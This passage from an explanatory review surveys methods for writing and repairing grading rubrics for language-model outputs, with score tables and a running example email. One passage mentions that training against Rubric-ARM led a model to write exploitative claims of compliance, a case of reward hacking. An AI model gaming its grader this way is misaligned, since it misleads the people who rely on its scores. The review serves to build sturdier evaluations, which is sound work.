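In one case, all eight scripts included every requested element. The replacement requirement was that the ending explain the earlier events. In one script, the ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained, so the script scored zero. Another script kept full marks because its ending accounted for the clues.

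Tian and colleagues also compared requirements that reward a desired quality with requirements that penalise a flaw seen in the scripts. The final scores, out of 100, come from twelve fixed measures of script quality:

| Rubrics used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| Replacements reward desired qualities | 73.96 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.63 |
| Replacements penalise observed flaws | 75.80 |

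Starting from criticisms therefore worked best. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and scored the final scripts, so its scores may have been biased towards its own standards. However, human judges also preferred the results. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each. The majority chose the flaw-focused version in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric version in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine.

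New requirements must do more than spread out the scores. Tian and colleagues adapted a rival method that keeps the added requirements on which scores vary most. Their version averaged 70.37, slightly worse than the fixed rubrics. This fits the earlier finding that choosing requirements by how well they separate responses can select invalid ones.

In the training experiment, later scripts mostly continued to meet the requirements that the system had replaced, so replacing them did little harm. An analyst grading responses should still keep old requirements, such as R6, when adding new ones.

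A model should also check whether the rubric already covers a fault before adding a requirement for it. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of this check. A model reads two responses and lists the faults it can confirm from the prompt and the responses alone. It writes a new requirement only if the rubric covers none of these faults and doesn't already separate the two responses, and it adds nothing when in doubt.

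For emails A and B, the check would correctly add nothing, because R3 already covers the invented phone number and R2 covers the excessive length. But if email A also contained an insult that no requirement covered, the check would still add nothing, because the rubric already covers the phone number. An analyst should instead check each fault separately.

Rubrics updated this way led to an average score of 51.04 on instruction-following tests, compared with 50.51 for fixed rubrics. The paper's main method, which makes the prompt harder when a model has mastered it, scored 51.96. Making the prompt harder may be better for training, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to grade responses to the original prompt.

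### Searching for bad responses that pass

The email with the invented stairlift got full marks under the first version of the rubric, and the analyst discovered the problem only because a new model happened to write it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for such responses deliberately. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written from the prompt and repeats these steps:

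1. A model writes a response that should pass every requirement but has a serious defect.
2. A judge checks that the response really gets full marks.
3. A second judge checks that the defect is present and makes the response substantially worse.
4. A model repairs the rubric. The system accepts the repair only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid requirements are intact.

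The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the system adds a check for this error. Such repairs could continue indefinitely, since another response might give the wrong population. In the third step, the system limits them by judging how much harm the defect does.

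The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs, with these average results:

| How the system wrote or revised the rubric | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone, with no revision | 70.1% |
| Revised using described defects, without writing any bad responses | 71.7% |
| Revised using responses that pass but have no deliberate defects | 72.8% |
| Revised using deliberately bad responses that pass | 77.1% |

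Writing a bad response was much more useful than describing a possible defect. On a set of difficult chat questions, revising from descriptions alone lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%, probably because a model can easily describe a defect that isn't really a problem, then write a requirement that penalises good responses. The comparison with responses that have no deliberate defects is less clear, because that version also left out the second judge, which may explain some of the difference.

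The benefit of repair also depends on the model that writes the rubric. On JudgeBench, repair raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. A strong model can probably work out the answer and include it in the first draft. GPT-4o's prompt-derived rubrics may have done poorly partly because GPT-4o is an older model and the experiment forbade requirements that answered the question.

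RubricArmor's main weakness is that one model plays nearly every role. If the model fails to detect that an email with an invented stairlift could strand Ms Okafor, it may neither write such an email nor mark one as defective. The researchers acknowledge that mistakes in judging defects can end up in the rubric.

### Adding requirements and removing bad ones

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, combine a search for bad responses with several other steps. They set three aims for a rubric:

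- **Discrimination:** better responses get higher scores.
- **Coverage:** the rubric includes the relevant demands and the faults that models actually show, so flawed responses don't score well.
- **Headroom:** the rubric can still detect differences in quality between responses by stronger, future models.

A rubric can achieve the first aim without the third. For example, the 120-word limit separates email B from the others today, but it won't distinguish between responses once every model can count words reliably.

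Rubricon uses sample responses from a strong model and a weak one, and calculates an *edge* for each requirement:

edge = strong model's pass rate − weak model's pass rate

If the strong model meets a requirement 80% of the time and the weak model 30%, the edge is 0.5. A negative edge suggests that the requirement rewards the wrong thing. The system writes five draft rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then adds requirements from the other drafts and any explicit demands that are still missing.

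Next, a model writes deliberately weak responses. A reviewing model, which sees the task and one response but not the rubric, lists the response's defects. The system turns any defects the rubric doesn't cover into requirements. Another model then tries to write a response that meets the whole rubric, and the reviewer lists what a high-quality answer would still need. Finally, the system deletes requirements with an edge below −0.10 and any that an evasive or weak response could satisfy.

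To measure the effect of each step, the researchers ranked responses from eight other models, first with the generated rubric and then with one written by experts. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Stage of the first round | Correlation with expert rankings | Average number of requirements |
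|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Draft with the highest average edge | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding requirements from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| After adding missing explicit demands | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After using deliberately weak responses | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After looking for gaps in complete-looking responses | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After deleting bad requirements | 0.408 | 26.7 |

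A second round raised the correlation to 0.428. The largest gain within the first round came from the deliberately weak responses, which agrees with the RubricArmor results. Deleting requirements also helped, so a longer rubric isn't necessarily better. But because the steps build on each other, the table doesn't show how well any of them would work alone.

The rule for deleting requirements could do serious harm in the email example. Suppose a strong model addresses Ms Okafor's need for access but often invents a stairlift, while a weak model never mentions access. The weak model would then pass R3, which forbids invented offers of help, more often than the strong one. R3 would have a negative edge, so the system would delete it, even though it is the requirement that catches the most dangerous email.

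*Rubrics on Trial* addresses the opposite problem, unnecessary requirements. It uses the test described earlier, which checks whether a strong response that breaks a requirement gets better when it is changed to comply. Yang and colleagues start with an empty rubric, and a tie counts against a proposed requirement. When the system splits a requirement, it tests each part separately, so a useless part isn't accepted just because another part is useful.

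They also give a mathematical reason for judging rubrics by the responses that satisfy them. Suppose training made a model meet the whole rubric but otherwise changed its behaviour as little as possible. Then, for a prompt x and a response y,

P(y | x) after training = P(y | x, y meets the rubric) before training

The trained model would behave like the original with all its failing responses removed. The better of two rubrics would then be the one whose passing responses are better on average, which one could check without training a model. Actual training often differs from this ideal because it can make a model write exploits that it would rarely have written before, such as the claims of compliance that appeared after training with Rubric-ARM.

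### Combining several writers

According to Tkachenko and colleagues, another system, RubricHub, combines requirements from several models and compares high-quality responses. Using several models is sensible because one model's requirements may cover a need that another's miss. More drafts from the same model may not have this benefit. In Rubricon, adding requirements from the four unused drafts made the rubrics longer without improving the average correlation with experts.

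That result doesn't show how much different models would add, because GPT-5.1 wrote all five drafts. But in the earlier experiment with sample responses, GPT-4o wrote better rubrics after reading Gemini's responses than after reading its own. Even so, models share many errors, so several models can still miss the same need. The number of drafts that include a requirement doesn't necessarily reflect its importance, and the most valuable one may appear only once, so someone still has to decide which requirements to keep.

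### How model-written rubrics compare with people's

Tkachenko and colleagues compared several automatic methods with experts' rubrics for professional, consumer, legal, financial and medical tasks. They also tested how often each method agreed with people's preferences on RubricBench. The first four columns show the correlation with expert rankings:

| Method | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench | RubricBench accuracy |
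|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 57.5% |
| An AI agent that chooses its own procedure | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 | 59.3% |
| Splitting and filtering | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 58.7% |
| Rubricon | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 | 59.8% |

Rubricon did best on every test, but even its rankings often differed from the experts'. On RubricBench, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the differences between the methods in the table are small enough to be chance. RubricBench deliberately includes difficult cases, but the accuracy covers only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10, so the rubrics were often wrong even when they clearly favoured one response. In Liu and Wang's comparison with RubricBench's experts, the best system covered less than half of the experts' requirements.

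The comparison is probably unfair to OpenRubrics. The judge saw each response with a single requirement and without the prompt, so it could check a specific requirement such as "gives both dates, 9 March and 13 March", but not a general one such as "all details are relevant". OpenRubrics also wrote its rubrics from the prompt alone, using a much smaller model.

Rubricon, however, had some help from experts. For PRBench, where it agreed most with the experts, it used their step-by-step reasoning about each task, and for HealthBench it used an expert's example response. Its results on these two benchmarks therefore don't show what a model can do by itself.

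The experts' rubrics are also imperfect as a standard. Tkachenko and colleagues left out ProfBench's chemistry tasks because some expert requirements were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that HealthBench's human-written example responses scored poorly on its own expert rubrics. When a model-written rubric differs from an expert one, the error may therefore be in the expert rubric.

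Rubrics that match experts only moderately can still be useful for training. Training a model on medical prompts with Rubricon's rubrics raised its score by 20.5% in relative terms, with the judge applying physicians' rubrics. Its final score was 4.5% higher than that of a model trained with the splitting and filtering method.

### Which steps to hand over

The evidence supports having models draft requirements, quote the passages that show a difference, and write bad responses that pass the current rubric. Models can also regrade every saved response after a revision, if a person has tested the judge. These steps are tedious for people to do, but the results are quick to check. For example, a person can read an email that mentions an invented stairlift in much less time than it would take to come up with that error.

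Choosing which requirements to keep is harder to automate. Picking the best of Rubricon's five drafts by their average edge raised the correlation with experts by only 0.005. In *Rubrics on Trial*, models that compared two rubrics by reading them usually picked the wrong one. People may not be much better, since Yang and colleagues note that even experts can struggle to compare rubrics. The analyst should therefore look at the responses a proposed requirement would pass or fail, rather than choose between lists by how sensible they sound.

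A person who knows the task should also check the ranking or the alleged defect behind each new requirement, because a system that starts with the wrong response as the winner will write a plausible explanation for the mistake. They should check any facts in the requirements too. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve automatically generated rubrics, which they consider much quicker than writing rubrics from scratch.

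For the email to Ms Okafor, that person is the building manager. A model can point out that nobody has mentioned access and propose R5. But only the manager can find out whether there is a ground-floor flat Ms Okafor could use that week, and she knows best whether she needs to go out.
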